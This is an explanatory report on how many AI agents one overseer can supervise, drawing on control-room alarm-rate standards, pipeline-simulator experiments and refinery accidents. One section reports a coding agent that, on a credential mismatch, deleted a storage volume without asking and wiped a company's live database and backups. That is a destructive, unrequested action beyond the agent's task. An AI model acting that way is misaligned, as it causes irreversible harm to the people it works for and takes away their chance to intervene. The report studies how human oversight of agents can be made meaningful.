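# How Many AI Agents One Person Can Supervise

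## What does it mean to supervise many AI agents at once?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Supervising an agent means noticing and understanding what it does wrong, and stopping or correcting it. The person who has this job is the overseer, and the number of agents assigned to one overseer at a time is the oversight ratio. Companies now run dozens or thousands of agents and name a person as their overseer. Whether such a person can do anything useful is a question older than AI agents. Refineries, power stations and chemical plants have for decades put one operator in charge of a largely automatic process and measured how the operator copes.

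### An agent's hour and an operator's shift

Most current agents consist of a large language model, which reads and produces text, and software that runs it in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as three repeated steps: planning how to make progress, acting with the available tools, and observing the outcome. An agent asked to fix a billing error might search the code, open six files, change two of them, run the tests, read the failure message and change one of the files back, all without human input between steps.

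The best figures on how much work an agent does in an hour come from the AI developer Anthropic, which studies the use of its own coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each instruction from a person led to around ten actions on average, sometimes over a hundred, and the agent wrote about 2,400 words in the process. An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), measured how long the agent worked after each instruction. The median was about 45 seconds, and the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. The two studies used different samples, and one figure is an average and the other a median, so combining them gives only a rough estimate, but an agent that never had to wait for its user would plausibly take several hundred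 actions an hour. A person who reads 240 words a minute needs ten minutes to read 2,400 words, so an overseer who tried to read everything would fall behind a single agent.

A control-room operator's shift is quieter. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes plants where normal running and shutdown may be automatic, while start-up and abnormal conditions are handled manually. The operator watches displays, perhaps keeps a log, and either takes over or calls someone more experienced when something goes wrong. Operators who ran a process by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

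Plant operators and overseers of agents both handle the exceptions while automation runs the process. Friedrichsen's blog series *AI and the ironies of automation*, which applies Bainbridge's paper to agents, describes some differences between the two jobs. A plant operator may have seconds to prevent an accident, while most office work has no such deadline. But plant designers work hard on displays that show trouble at a glance, whereas an agent typically gives its overseer a plan of 50 or 100 lines, sometimes several hundred, in a tone of complete confidence. The overseer also has the separate job of telling the agents what to do.

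Neither kind of overseer can look at everything, so both depend on signals. In a control room, an alarm is a signal that a problem needs a timely response from the operator. The equivalent for AI agents is an alert, an item that an agent or a system monitoring it sends to a person for attention. A false alarm is an alarm or alert that requires no action. A miss is a problem that the person or monitoring system fails to catch.

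### Approving, answering alerts, reviewing

In late April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine task for PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. It was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. Instead of stopping to ask, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, according to Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). The volume held the company's live database. The database and all its backups were gone in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), and the outage lasted 30 hours. The founder put much of the blame on the surrounding systems. By his account in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*,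 the hosting company's interface accepted the deletion in one call with no confirmation step, the backups were on the same volume as the data, and access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach the live database from staging.

A person could have supervised this agent before the act, during the work or afterwards.

An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse the agent's next action before it runs. A prompt would have come while the database was still intact and there was no time pressure, but it would have worked only if the overseer recognised the volume. Someone who assumed that a staging task touches only staging storage would have clicked yes. The overseer would also have to read all the other prompts to catch that one. If an agent takes 200 actions in an hour and each prompt takes ten seconds to read properly, the reading takes 33 minutes, and a second such agent pushes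 the total past an hour. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "dozens or hundreds" of such decisions a day, of which users approve 97%. In August 2026 the company made an automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Answering alerts while the work goes on takes far less attention, because the overseer looks only at what the agent or its monitor flags. An alert on the deletion would have come too late, since the overseer would have had at most nine seconds to see it, understand it and stop the call. An alert on the credential mismatch, or on the agent's use of a token with wider permissions than its task required, might have arrived in time. But somebody would have had to decide beforehand that such events deserve a person's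 attention, and most credential errors in a test environment are presumably harmless.

Reviewing the records afterwards takes the least effort, because the overseer can choose when to do it and read only a sample. It would not have saved the database, but it would have revealed the broad tokens, the missing confirmation step and the misplaced backups, all of which a company can fix before it deploys another agent. If the backups had been on a separate volume, review alone might have been nearly enough, since someone could have restored the data. Instead, Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the loss of months of data.

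How early a person has to step in depends a good deal on whether anyone can undo the action. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At 200 actions an hour, asking for approval of only those would produce one or two prompts, which is bearable. But the estimate relies on a language model judging each action in isolation. As PocketOS shows, whether the deletion of a volume is reversible depends on where the backups are stored, which can't be determined from the command alone.

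### When supervision is meaningful

To supervise AI agents, a person must notice problems, understand them, have the authority and means to act, and act before harm is done. Someone who fails to meet any of these requirements is not supervising the agents, even if the organisation chart names them as the supervisor.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025), a review of what oversight and control mean inside and outside AI, sets similar conditions. It treats understanding and the ability to detect failures as requirements for any oversight, and adds that in real-time oversight the person must be able to intervene before the damage appears. It also describes systems that include a person only to satisfy a formal requirement, with no room for that person's judgment. Such a person lacks authority, however attentive they are. The paper argues that real-time oversight of a language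 model's changes to complex software is not meaningful, because often even the software's active developers don't understand what a change will do. That seems too strong for a deletion command, whose effect is plain to anyone who knows what the volume holds, but it is probably right for a change spread over forty files of an old system.

The oversight ratio mainly affects the last test. With one agent, the time from alert to action is the time the overseer takes to notice the alert, understand it and act. With thirty agents, it also includes any time the alert waits while the overseer deals with another agent's problem. The total has to be shorter than the time the harm takes to happen. An approval prompt avoids this time limit because the action waits for the person, but the agent then stands idle, which gives the overseer a reason to hurry.

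### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The nearest thing to these tests in law is the AI Act's provision on human oversight, which the European Commission's *Article 14* gives as amended to July 2026. It concerns "high-risk" systems, a legal category, and obliges their providers to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be in a position to do:

| Test | Closest wording in the Act |
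|---|---|
| Notices the problem | Monitor the system's operation and detect anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance (4a) |
| Understands it | Understand the system's capacities and limitations (4a) and correctly interpret its output (4c) |
| Has authority and means | Disregard, override or reverse the output (4d); interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar (4e) |
| Acts before the harm | No time limit; oversight "shall aim to prevent or minimise" risks (paragraph 2) |

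The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Authority here has its ordinary sense of a mandate from the employer. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. The table has no row for automation bias because it is a reason people fail to notice or understand.

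Neither article limits how many systems one person may oversee. Article 14's only headcount rule sets a minimum number of people. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 expressly leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources. A company that put one trained person with a stop button in charge of 500 agents would not obviously breach the wording, although a regulator could argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee that many, or that the arrangement is not commensurate with the risk.

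These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A coding agent at a car-rental software firm would probably fall outside both annexes.

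### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's paper is the classic argument against the Act's assumption that a person with the right training and tools can watch an automatic system well.

She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of the remaining tasks. The operator must still monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Experiments on vigilance, which she traced to Mackworth in 1950, had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Automatic alarms must therefore detect rare faults, and then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator write a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

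The plant uses a computer because it can make decisions faster than a person and take more variables into account. The person therefore cannot check those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

Taking over goes badly because operators lose skills they don't use, along with the running picture of the process that manual operators came in early to build. Yet they take over when something is abnormal and the work needs more skill than usual. Better automation gives them less practice, so she thought the most successful systems might need the largest investment in training.

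Bainbridge's argument may not fully carry over to agents. Her paper relies on other people's studies and has no experiment of its own, and the half-hour limit applies to displays where almost nothing happens. Someone overseeing thirty busy agents has plenty to read, but the situation is much the same because errors are rare. Anthropic is more hopeful, saying that good oversight lies in "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and does not require approval of every action. But Bainbridge thought automation undermines people's ability to intervene, so Anthropic's claim depends on whether overseers keep enough skill and know enough about what is happening. She did not count on people to stop failures that unfold within seconds, which would include the database lost in nine seconds. She wrote that such failures need a reliable automatic response, and that if none is possible and the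 consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built.

### Why no single number will do

If each agent sends two alerts an hour and each alert takes three minutes to understand and settle, one agent takes up six minutes of its overseer's time every hour, and ten agents fill the hour. With half as many alerts, one person could supervise twenty agents. If there were still two alerts an hour but each took six minutes, the limit would be five. Fewer alerts are not always better, though, because dealing with frequent alarms gives operators practice during their ordinary work, as Bainbridge noted.

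The ceiling also assumes that alerts can wait. If harm follows an alert within a minute, even two agents may be too many for one person, since the second can raise an alert while the overseer is still busy with the first. Nothing so far accounts for how serious a miss would be. Ten agents that draft product descriptions can share an overseer who overlooks one bad draft in twenty, because somebody will correct it next week. If the same ten agents had the passwords to live databases, one miss in twenty would be intolerable, even with the same alerts and the same three minutes for each. Anyone who gives a ratio of agents to overseers must therefore also state the alert rate, the handling time, the time available before harm and how serious a miss would be. Industrial plants have the longest experience with the alert rate, and their guidelines limit how many alarms one operator should get in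 ten minutes.

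## How many alarms can a control-room operator handle?

The most widely used limits come from EEMUA 191, a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published in 1999. Companies that use alarm systems wrote it with input from the UK's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The International Society of Automation published a formal standard, ISA 18.2, in 2009, and the International Electrotechnical Commission published another, IEC 62682, in 2014. EEMUA describes both as aligned with its guide.

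All three use the alarm rate, which is the number of new alarms one operator receives in a fixed period, usually ten minutes. The rate excludes alarms that were already on when the period began and alarms that are logged without appearing on that operator's screen.

### One scale for normal running, another for upsets

EEMUA 191 allows a much higher alarm rate in the minutes after an upset than it does as a long-term average. An upset is a disturbance that takes the plant out of normal running, such as a compressor tripping.

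| New alarms in ten minutes | As a long-term average | In the first ten minutes after an upset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal is to stay below this | Manageable |
| 2 | Manageable | Manageable |
| 5 | Probably too demanding | Manageable, perhaps with difficulty |
| 10 | Very likely unacceptable | The edge of manageable |
| 20 to 100 | Unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
| Over 100 | Unacceptable | Operators abandon the alarm system |

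Most of these figures appear in *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, a *Chemical Processing* article by the human-factors engineer David Strobhar and Craig Harvey of Louisiana State University. For the last row, the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) warns that operators facing as few as ten alarms a minute in an emergency will quickly abandon the alarm list and look for the problem some other way.

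The two standards set similar targets. According to *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guidance note from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, they aim for an average of about one alarm every ten minutes and no more than ten in any ten minutes. They also limit alarm floods, periods with more alarms than one operator can handle, to less than 1% of the plant's time. A flood is usually defined as starting with a ten-minute period of more than ten new alarms and lasting until a period with fewer than five. If a plant produces 14, 8, 6 and 3 alarms in four successive periods, the flood lasts half an hour, although only the first period exceeded ten. A week has 1,008 ten-minute periods, so the 1% limit allows about ten of them to be in flood.

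Floods have a separate limit because an average can hide them. VanCamp (2016), in *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, gives the example of a plant that averaged 16.5 alarms an hour. That is above the usual target of 12 but below the 18 at which a typical site takes action, so a manager might well leave it alone. The rate was a comfortable 7.9 an hour outside floods but 100.7 during them. These figures imply that the plant was in flood about 9% of the time.

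EEMUA's third edition, in 2013, dealt with this by grading normal running and upsets separately. For upsets, a plant takes the worst ten minutes of each day and averages them over a month. The new edition also cut the number of performance levels from five to four, and Nicolson (2014), in *EEMUA 191*, shows one set of alarm data moving from mostly "robust" to "stable" only because the grading had changed. A plant that compares its record across editions could therefore mistake a change in grading for a decline in performance.

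The current edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), still has separate tables for the long-term average and for a major upset, and grades systems as overloaded, reactive, stable or robust. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) lists the changes as a new structure, terms aligned with the standards, and material on remote sites. This suggests that EEMUA reorganized the guide but kept the basic scheme.

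### Where the numbers came from

The limits rest mainly on surveys and on the judgement of people who run plants. Bransby and Jenkinson (1998) surveyed alarm systems in chemical and power plants for the HSE and described the survey in *Alarming performance*. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, their full report to the HSE concluded that the alarm problems behind the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery were widespread in industry and preventable.

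EEMUA 191 grew largely out of that report (Atkinson, 2015, *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*), and its targets drew on the survey's study of industry norms (Metzger, *ASM Alarm Management Guidelines and ISA-18.2*). But the goal of fewer than one alarm in ten minutes was far stricter than what most operators were used to. Strobhar and Harvey give the HSE survey's average as five alarms in ten minutes, and Atkinson, who cites the survey and the 2013 guide, gives two to four.

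VanCamp, who sits on the ISA 18.2 committee, writes that the targets in all three documents largely reflect the practical experience of the companies on the committees, and that they still need to be validated by human-factors research. But the Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, an industry group that had supported EEMUA's work, thought the targets so demanding that it ran its own study. Metzger reports that this study, which Reising, Downs and Bayn published in 2004, found the targets appropriate for the load on an operator.

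The time an operator needs to respond is also an argument for the goal of one alarm in ten minutes. The IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to need about ten minutes, on average, to evaluate the situation, correct it and see the process respond. Suppose the alarm is for a high level in a tank. The operator checks what is flowing in and out, opens a valve, and then waits for the level to fall to be sure that this was the right response. At one alarm in ten minutes, the operator can finish with the tank before the next alarm. However, the Safety Centre cites no measurement for the ten-minute figure. The operator also isn't busy the whole time, and could give a second alarm some attention while the level is falling.

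Atkinson examined a different number in the same guide. EEMUA 191 includes a questionnaire in which operators rate how useful each alarm was, and it sets a target score of less than 2.0. The first edition warned that this target came from industrial experience and had no fundamental theory behind it. The third edition kept the target but dropped the warning. When Atkinson had trained operators rate identical alarms in a simulator, their agreement was 0.18 in one exercise and 0.20 in another, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.67 is a common minimum for even tentative conclusions. These findings don't count against the alarm-rate limits, but they are a reason to ask what evidence supports those limits.

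### What plants achieve

Some experienced engineers thought EEMUA's targets were unrealistic, so the ASM Consortium collected alarm records from 37 consoles at its members' sites. Each console covered the part of a plant that one operator runs in normal conditions. Strobhar and Harvey report a mean of 2.3 alarms in ten minutes and a median of 1.77. More than half the consoles missed the goal of less than one, but at least half stayed under two, which EEMUA calls manageable. Some much busier consoles raised the mean above the median.

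The peaks were far worse. In *Improved Process Performance Using "Best Practices" in Alarm Management*, Hewitt and Andow (2009) report that every console reached ten alarms in ten minutes at least once during the study, and 60% of them passed 100. The study had 90 months of data. If that is the total for all 37 consoles, each contributed less than two and a half months on average, so most of these operators could expect a burst of 100 alarms several times in a career, and perhaps every year.

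Hewitt and Andow found that normal alarm rates had improved greatly in the preceding years, mostly because plants had applied EEMUA's guidance. The main tool was rationalisation, a review that keeps an alarm only if it has a defined cause, consequence, response and priority. But the peak alarm rate did not depend closely on how thoroughly a plant had rationalised its alarms. This makes sense if reviewers justify each alarm individually but a single failure sets off a hundred of them.

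The 37 consoles belonged to companies that had joined a consortium on abnormal situations, so they may well have been better than average. The Energy Institute's briefing gives averages of six alarms in ten minutes for oil and gas, nine for petrochemicals and eight for power, with peaks of 220, 180 and 350. These figures, which come from the software company Matrikon, should be treated with some caution because they don't match the daily totals in the same table. The table lists 2,000 alarms a day for power plants, which is nearly 14 in ten minutes rather than eight. Still, other sources put many plants far above the limits. Metzger cites a 2005 study of consortium sites in which some missed the targets by a factor of ten or more, and the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) warns that compliance may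 require cutting alarms by about a factor of ten.

Lloyd's Register found the same problem on ships when it compared about 48,000 hours of records from 11 ships with the targets in IEC 62682 and EEMUA 191. There were too many alarms during upsets, and an overwhelming number had little operational value.

Records like these can't show whether the limits are right. A plant with five alarms in ten minutes may be overloading its operators, or the limit it exceeds may be stricter than necessary. To find out, researchers have to vary the alarm rate and observe how operators respond.

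### The Louisiana State University experiments

The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of operating companies and automation vendors, commissioned Louisiana State University to study how many alarms an operator can handle. The researchers used a liquid-pipeline simulator and measured how long people took to acknowledge and respond to an alarm, and whether they responded correctly.

*Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010) describes the first experiment, which had 39 volunteers. Strobhar and Harvey say they were students of engineering and construction management. Each volunteer handled 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 alarms in ten minutes on each of two displays, making ten scenarios in all. One display listed alarms in order of time and the other grouped them by priority. Response times were the same at 1, 2, 5 and 10 alarms but significantly longer at 20.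 Uhack calls the drop in performance at 20 alarms severe, though it was smaller with the grouped display. The students kept up with high-priority alarms partly by neglecting low-priority ones.

The breaking point for these students was somewhere between 10 and 20 alarms, but the experiment tested no rate in between. Strobhar and Harvey acknowledge its weaknesses. The participants were novices, each run lasted only ten minutes, and high-priority alarms were as common as low-priority ones. In a plant that follows the standards, only about 5% of alarms are high-priority.

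The second experiment addressed all three. In *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011), 25 pipeline and refinery operators worked for an hour at a time with 15, 20, 25 or 30 alarms every ten minutes. This time 80% of the alarms had low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. The operators took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest. Response times differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms, and at 30 a queue began to form. Strobhar and Harvey attribute the queue to the extra time operators needed to assess new alarms. Like the students, the professionals handled the more important alarms first and let the low-priority ones wait.

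The result at 30 alarms is a little hard to interpret because Buddaraju tested 15 alarms only with a chronological list and 30 only with a display that grouped them by priority. The grouped display gave slightly better average times, although the difference was not statistically significant. If the display had any effect, it probably made 30 alarms look easier than they would have been on the chronological list.

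The mix of priorities matters more. In the second experiment, a professional who got 30 alarms in ten minutes saw one or two with high priority. A student saw three or four at 10 alarms and about seven at 20. So the experiment with professionals can't show how an experienced operator would cope with 30 alarms if ten of them were serious.

Experience helped at the higher alarm rate. When the professionals repeated part of the students' test, they did about as well as the students at 10 alarms in ten minutes but were about twice as fast at 20. A company that assessed its operators only when alarms were infrequent would miss the advantage of experience.

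### Does the 26 seconds include waiting?

At 26 seconds each, the 30 alarms in the second experiment would take 780 seconds to handle, but the operators had only 600. By this calculation, they had 30% more work than time and could have sustained at most 23 alarms in ten minutes. The calculation is right only if the 26 seconds are handling time, the time a person needs to understand an alarm and act on it. If the clock started when the alarm appeared, the figure also includes time the alarm spent waiting while the operator dealt with another one.

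The published summaries of the experiment don't specify when timing started. Response time usually runs from the moment a signal appears, and some arithmetic supports that interpretation here. Suppose the operators answered every alarm in turn and spent 26 seconds handling each one. In an hour, 180 alarms would arrive and the operators would handle about 138, leaving about 42 unanswered. The last of those would wait about 18 minutes. The operators would be overwhelmed, but Strobhar and Harvey describe only a queue that began to develop, with low-priority alarms backing up.

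Now suppose the 26 seconds include waiting. A basic result of queueing theory, Little's law, states that the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays:

*L* = *λW* = (30 alarms / 600 seconds) × 26 seconds = 1.3 alarms

On average, then, 1.3 alarms were open at any moment, including the one the operator was working on. That fits the description much better. It also means that handling an alarm at this rate actually took less than 26 seconds, and less than 20 if the operators kept pace with the alarms.

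The figure for the lowest rate is probably the better estimate of handling time, because alarms that arrive 40 seconds apart on average overlap less often. At 19 seconds each, 15 alarms fill 285 of the 600 seconds, so the operator's utilisation (the share of working time spent on required tasks) is 48%. Thirty alarms would fill 570 seconds, or 95%. That work fits into ten minutes, but a queue is still likely because alarms arrive at uneven intervals and some take longer than others. An operator who falls behind has only 30 spare seconds in each ten minutes to catch up.

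The sum of 780 seconds is therefore probably too high, but the ceiling doesn't depend much on it. In 600 seconds, an operator has time for 23 alarms at 26 seconds each or about 32 at 19 seconds each, and the queue appeared at 30 alarms.

### Are the limits too strict?

Strobhar and Harvey conclude that the EEMUA and ISA numbers are conservative. Operators at a plant that meets them should be able to manage their alarms, and experienced operators could probably handle more. Strobhar goes further in Control Design's *The Keys to Operator Performance*. He calls ten alarms in ten minutes a very conservative number and complains that many companies are "beating themselves over their heads trying to reach that number." He has a point about the professionals, who handled two and a half times that rate for an hour before a queue formed.

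The same research programme also produced more cautious advice. The journal version of the student experiment, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2015), recommends no more than one alarm a minute, which matches the existing limit of ten in ten minutes. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* says an operator can possibly respond to ten alarms in ten minutes, but only for short periods and only if the alarms are simple. The second experiment contradicts the restriction to short periods, at least up to an hour. But its problems took an average of 19 seconds to deal with, so they can't have been very complicated, and the restriction to simple alarms may still hold.

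The main objection to Strobhar's reading is that the experiments gave operators no other duties. He and Harvey say they wanted an upper limit for alarm response alone, and they warn that alarm rates in isolation have limited meaning. A real operator also monitors the process, adjusts it, keeps records and talks to people in the field. HSE (2001), in a method for assessing control-room staffing, asks companies to minimise telephone calls, conversation and administration because these distractions make operators more likely to miss alarms.

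*The Alarm System from the Operator's Perspective* (Mattiasson, 1999) reports measurements of this other work at the Scanraff refinery in Sweden. Operators there took an average of 3.1 actions an hour through the control system in a normal week and 52.8 an hour during upsets, in addition to radio and telephone calls. During one compressor trip that lasted an hour and a half, the operator acknowledged alarms 204 times and took 79 actions, an average of one or the other every 19 seconds. Mattiasson did not consider it a major upset.

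If each control action during an upset takes 30 seconds, Scanraff's rate of nearly nine actions in ten minutes takes up about 264 of the 600 seconds. The remaining 336 seconds are enough for 17 alarms at 19 seconds each, or 12 at 26 seconds. The 30-second figure is a guess, and the calculation counts some work twice because many of the actions are responses to alarms, but it also leaves no time for the radio, the telephone or working out what has gone wrong. A limit of ten alarms in ten minutes looks reasonable for an operator in this position, and Strobhar's phrase "very conservative" looks too strong.

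The goal of one alarm in ten minutes during normal running is harder to defend as a limit on what people can do. At 19 seconds, one alarm takes up about 3% of the operator's time, and the students were no slower at ten alarms than at one. The better case for the goal is that, as the IChemE Safety Centre warns, operators stop believing alarms and develop habits of ignoring them if a stable plant produces too many. An experiment of ten minutes, or even an hour, is too short to detect such a habit. A plant running normally should also have few problems that need an operator, so a high alarm rate probably means that many of the alarms require no action. The goal is best used as a test of the alarm system, and the figure of ten is closer to a limit on what an operator can handle.

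Handling time is the most important part of this evidence for people who oversee AI agents. The operators' ceiling of 23 to 32 alarms in ten minutes applies to problems that take about 20 seconds each. If each alert takes three minutes, the ceiling falls to three. It falls to one if an alert takes ten minutes because the overseer has to read the agent's changes, correct them and wait for the tests to run.

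## What happened in plants when alarms came faster than people could act?

In the Louisiana experiments, alarms began to queue when 30 arrived in ten minutes. Before some real accidents, operators faced eight or nine times that rate. Investigators have reconstructed several of these cases from alarm logs, radio recordings and interviews. Other things also went wrong in each case, and in one the problem was that no alarms came.

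### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and the storm disrupted several of its units. The staff shut down most of the refinery but kept running the cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. At 1:23 pm, more than four hours after the storm, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from that unit and exploded. The explosion injured 26 people, none of them seriously.

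HSE's investigation found that a valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into a column it could not leave, and eventually spilled into the flare system, which burns off excess gas. The flare drum, a vessel that catches liquid on its way to the flare, also filled, and a corroded pipe at its outlet broke. The drum's high-level alarm had come on about 25 minutes before the explosion, but there is no sign that anyone saw it.

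In the last 10.7 minutes, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. Even if they had divided the work perfectly, each alarm would have had less than five seconds of one operator's attention, and the professionals in Louisiana needed about 19. With hundreds of newer alarms on top of it, the operators were unlikely to find the drum alarm later. The count is often used to explain why they missed that alarm, but it doesn't show how busy they were when the alarm came on, about 14 minutes before this period began.

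Alarm priorities wouldn't have helped the operators much, because 87% of the unit's roughly 2,040 configured alarms were high priority. If the 275 alarms had the same mix, about 239 of them were high priority. If only 5% had been, as the standards recommend, there would have been about 14, or seven per operator, few enough for two people to look at in ten minutes. This is only an illustration, since the alarms that sound in an upset may not have the same mix as the full set.

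HSE also criticised the displays, which gave no overview of the process. Comparing the liquid entering the column with the liquid leaving it would have revealed the shut valve hours earlier. The company had modified the system that emptied the flare drum without assessing all the consequences. The staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down, which would have stopped the flow even if nobody had noticed the shut valve.

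### BP-Husky Toledo, 2022

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) describes an alarm flood that lasted a whole day. The Board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. On the morning of 20 September 2022, a relief valve at the Ohio refinery shook a pipe so hard that a drain line broke off. The staff shut down the unit that treats naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to petrol, and bypassed the gas plant connected to it. The crude tower, which separates crude oil into its products, kept running, but it now had only one place to send its naphtha and was unstable for most of the day.

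The console received 3,712 alarms in 12 hours, an average of one every 12 seconds, and as many as 281 in ten minutes. From about 7:00 am until the fire at 6:46 pm, only two ten-minute periods had fewer than ten alarms. One person normally staffed the console. Two people staffed it that evening, one of whom had less than a month's experience working it alone.

At 5:41 pm a vessel at the top of the crude tower was filling so fast that an operator opened a valve to send naphtha into the bypassed gas plant. As the receiving vessel filled, an operator temporarily hid, or "shelved," its two high-level alarms. The naphtha overflowed through the bypass line into the fuel gas drum, which supplies the refinery's furnaces and normally holds only gas.

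The drum's high-level alarm came on at 6:10 pm. In the roughly seven minutes before the control room radioed the workers outside to check the drum, the console received 55 alarms. The workers began to drain the drum. They thought it held a mixture of water and amine, a treatment chemical, and did not know that naphtha was still pouring in. Two of them, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, opened more valves and released naphtha onto the ground. The vapour caught fire and killed them both. At 7:04 pm an operator realised where the naphtha was coming from and closed the valve, 83 minutes after it had opened.

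One operator would need more than 17 minutes to get through 55 alarms at 19 seconds each, and two operators would need nearly nine. A reply within seven minutes was fairly quick by that measure, perhaps because the drum alarm's colour marked it as high-priority. The investigators attribute the delay to the alarm flood, probably correctly, but a faster reply might have changed little. The reply was an order to drain the drum, and the brothers died while draining it. Somebody had to work out where the liquid came from and close the valve to stop the overflow.

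The most frequent alarm of the evening signalled high flow from the gas plant to the fuel gas drum, and it could have alerted the operators to the overflow. At 6:30 pm it went off 22 times in one minute. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. During a similar overflow in 2019, operators closed the same valve before any naphtha reached the furnaces.

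Repetition of this kind made up much of the flood. Between 5:30 and 6:45 pm the console received 765 alarms from 203 sources, and six sources produced 47% of them. Engineers can prevent most such repeats with a short delay or a deadband, which stops an alarm from resetting until the reading has returned to normal by a set margin. If each source had sounded only once, the rate would have fallen from 102 alarms in ten minutes to 27, or about 14 for each of the two operators. That would still have exceeded the usual limit, but the professionals in Louisiana coped with a higher rate.

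The investigators concluded that the operators could have stopped the flow in time if there had been fewer repeat alarms. That seems possible but not certain. The flow alarm would have been much easier to notice, but the operators would still have had to connect it with a valve that one of them had opened for a different reason.

Another alarm never sounded in the control room. At 6:39 pm, seven minutes before the fire, a detector near the drum measured enough flammable gas in the air to burn. A configuration error had disabled the detector's alarm at the console, although the reading was available there. A horn sounded beside the drum and can be heard in the background of a radio call at 6:40 pm.

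The refinery also had no automatic device to stop the naphtha when the receiving vessel was full. Engineers had identified one while designing the gas plant but left it out. The company investigated the overflow in 2019 but made no engineering change that would prevent another. The day shift had closed an outlet at the bottom of the same vessel without the night shift knowing, which left the night shift less time to act once the vessel began to fill. An automatic cut-off would have stopped this overflow however busy the operators were, so its absence looks like a more basic failure than the alarm flood.

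### How a monthly target can hide a seven-hour flood

The ISA 18.2 target allows alarm floods for up to 1% of the time, measured over at least 30 days, or 7.2 hours in a 30-day month. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board points out that a plant could have a seven-hour flood every month, all during one operator's shift, and still meet the target.

Seven continuous hours of alarm flood are much worse than seven hours spread over short bursts. Suppose a single operator gets 50 alarms in ten minutes and needs 19 seconds for each. That is 950 seconds of work, so the operator ends the ten minutes 350 seconds behind. If the next ten minutes are quiet, the operator can catch up in about six. If the flood lasts seven hours, the backlog grows to about four hours of work. The monthly percentage of time in flood is the same whether the 42 ten-minute periods are scattered or consecutive.

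The Toledo console had looked good on this measure before the accident. It was in flood 0.18% of the time in January 2022, 0.30% in February, and 0.69% on the day before the accident. On the day of the accident, it was in flood 68.75% of the time, or 16.5 hours. That was more than twice the allowance for the whole month, so September would have failed the target, but a manager who relied on monthly figures would not have known until October.

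The investigators recommended that the International Society of Automation add targets for the length, alarm count and peak rate of individual floods. They also asked the refinery to adopt EEMUA's separate scale for upsets. The refinery's new owner had done so by December 2024, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*. The owner now measures floods daily as well as monthly, and its process control team reviews every case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

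### Authority to stop the work

On the morning of the Toledo accident, before the drain line broke off, a worker radioed about the shaking pipe: "I don't know how much longer this pipe can take this." Workers outside asked at 7:48 am to bypass the equipment. The coordinator in the control room did not agree until 7:55, and by then a leak blocked the way to the bypass valve.

The refinery's written stop-work authority policy gave every employee the right and the duty to stop unsafe work. Some employees had used it before, but nobody stopped the crude tower during the long flood. One board operator later told investigators that he had considered the evening's events a "normal upset" and thought "we can get this." The coordinator ordered the refinery shut down at 6:27 pm, several minutes after naphtha had entered the furnaces.

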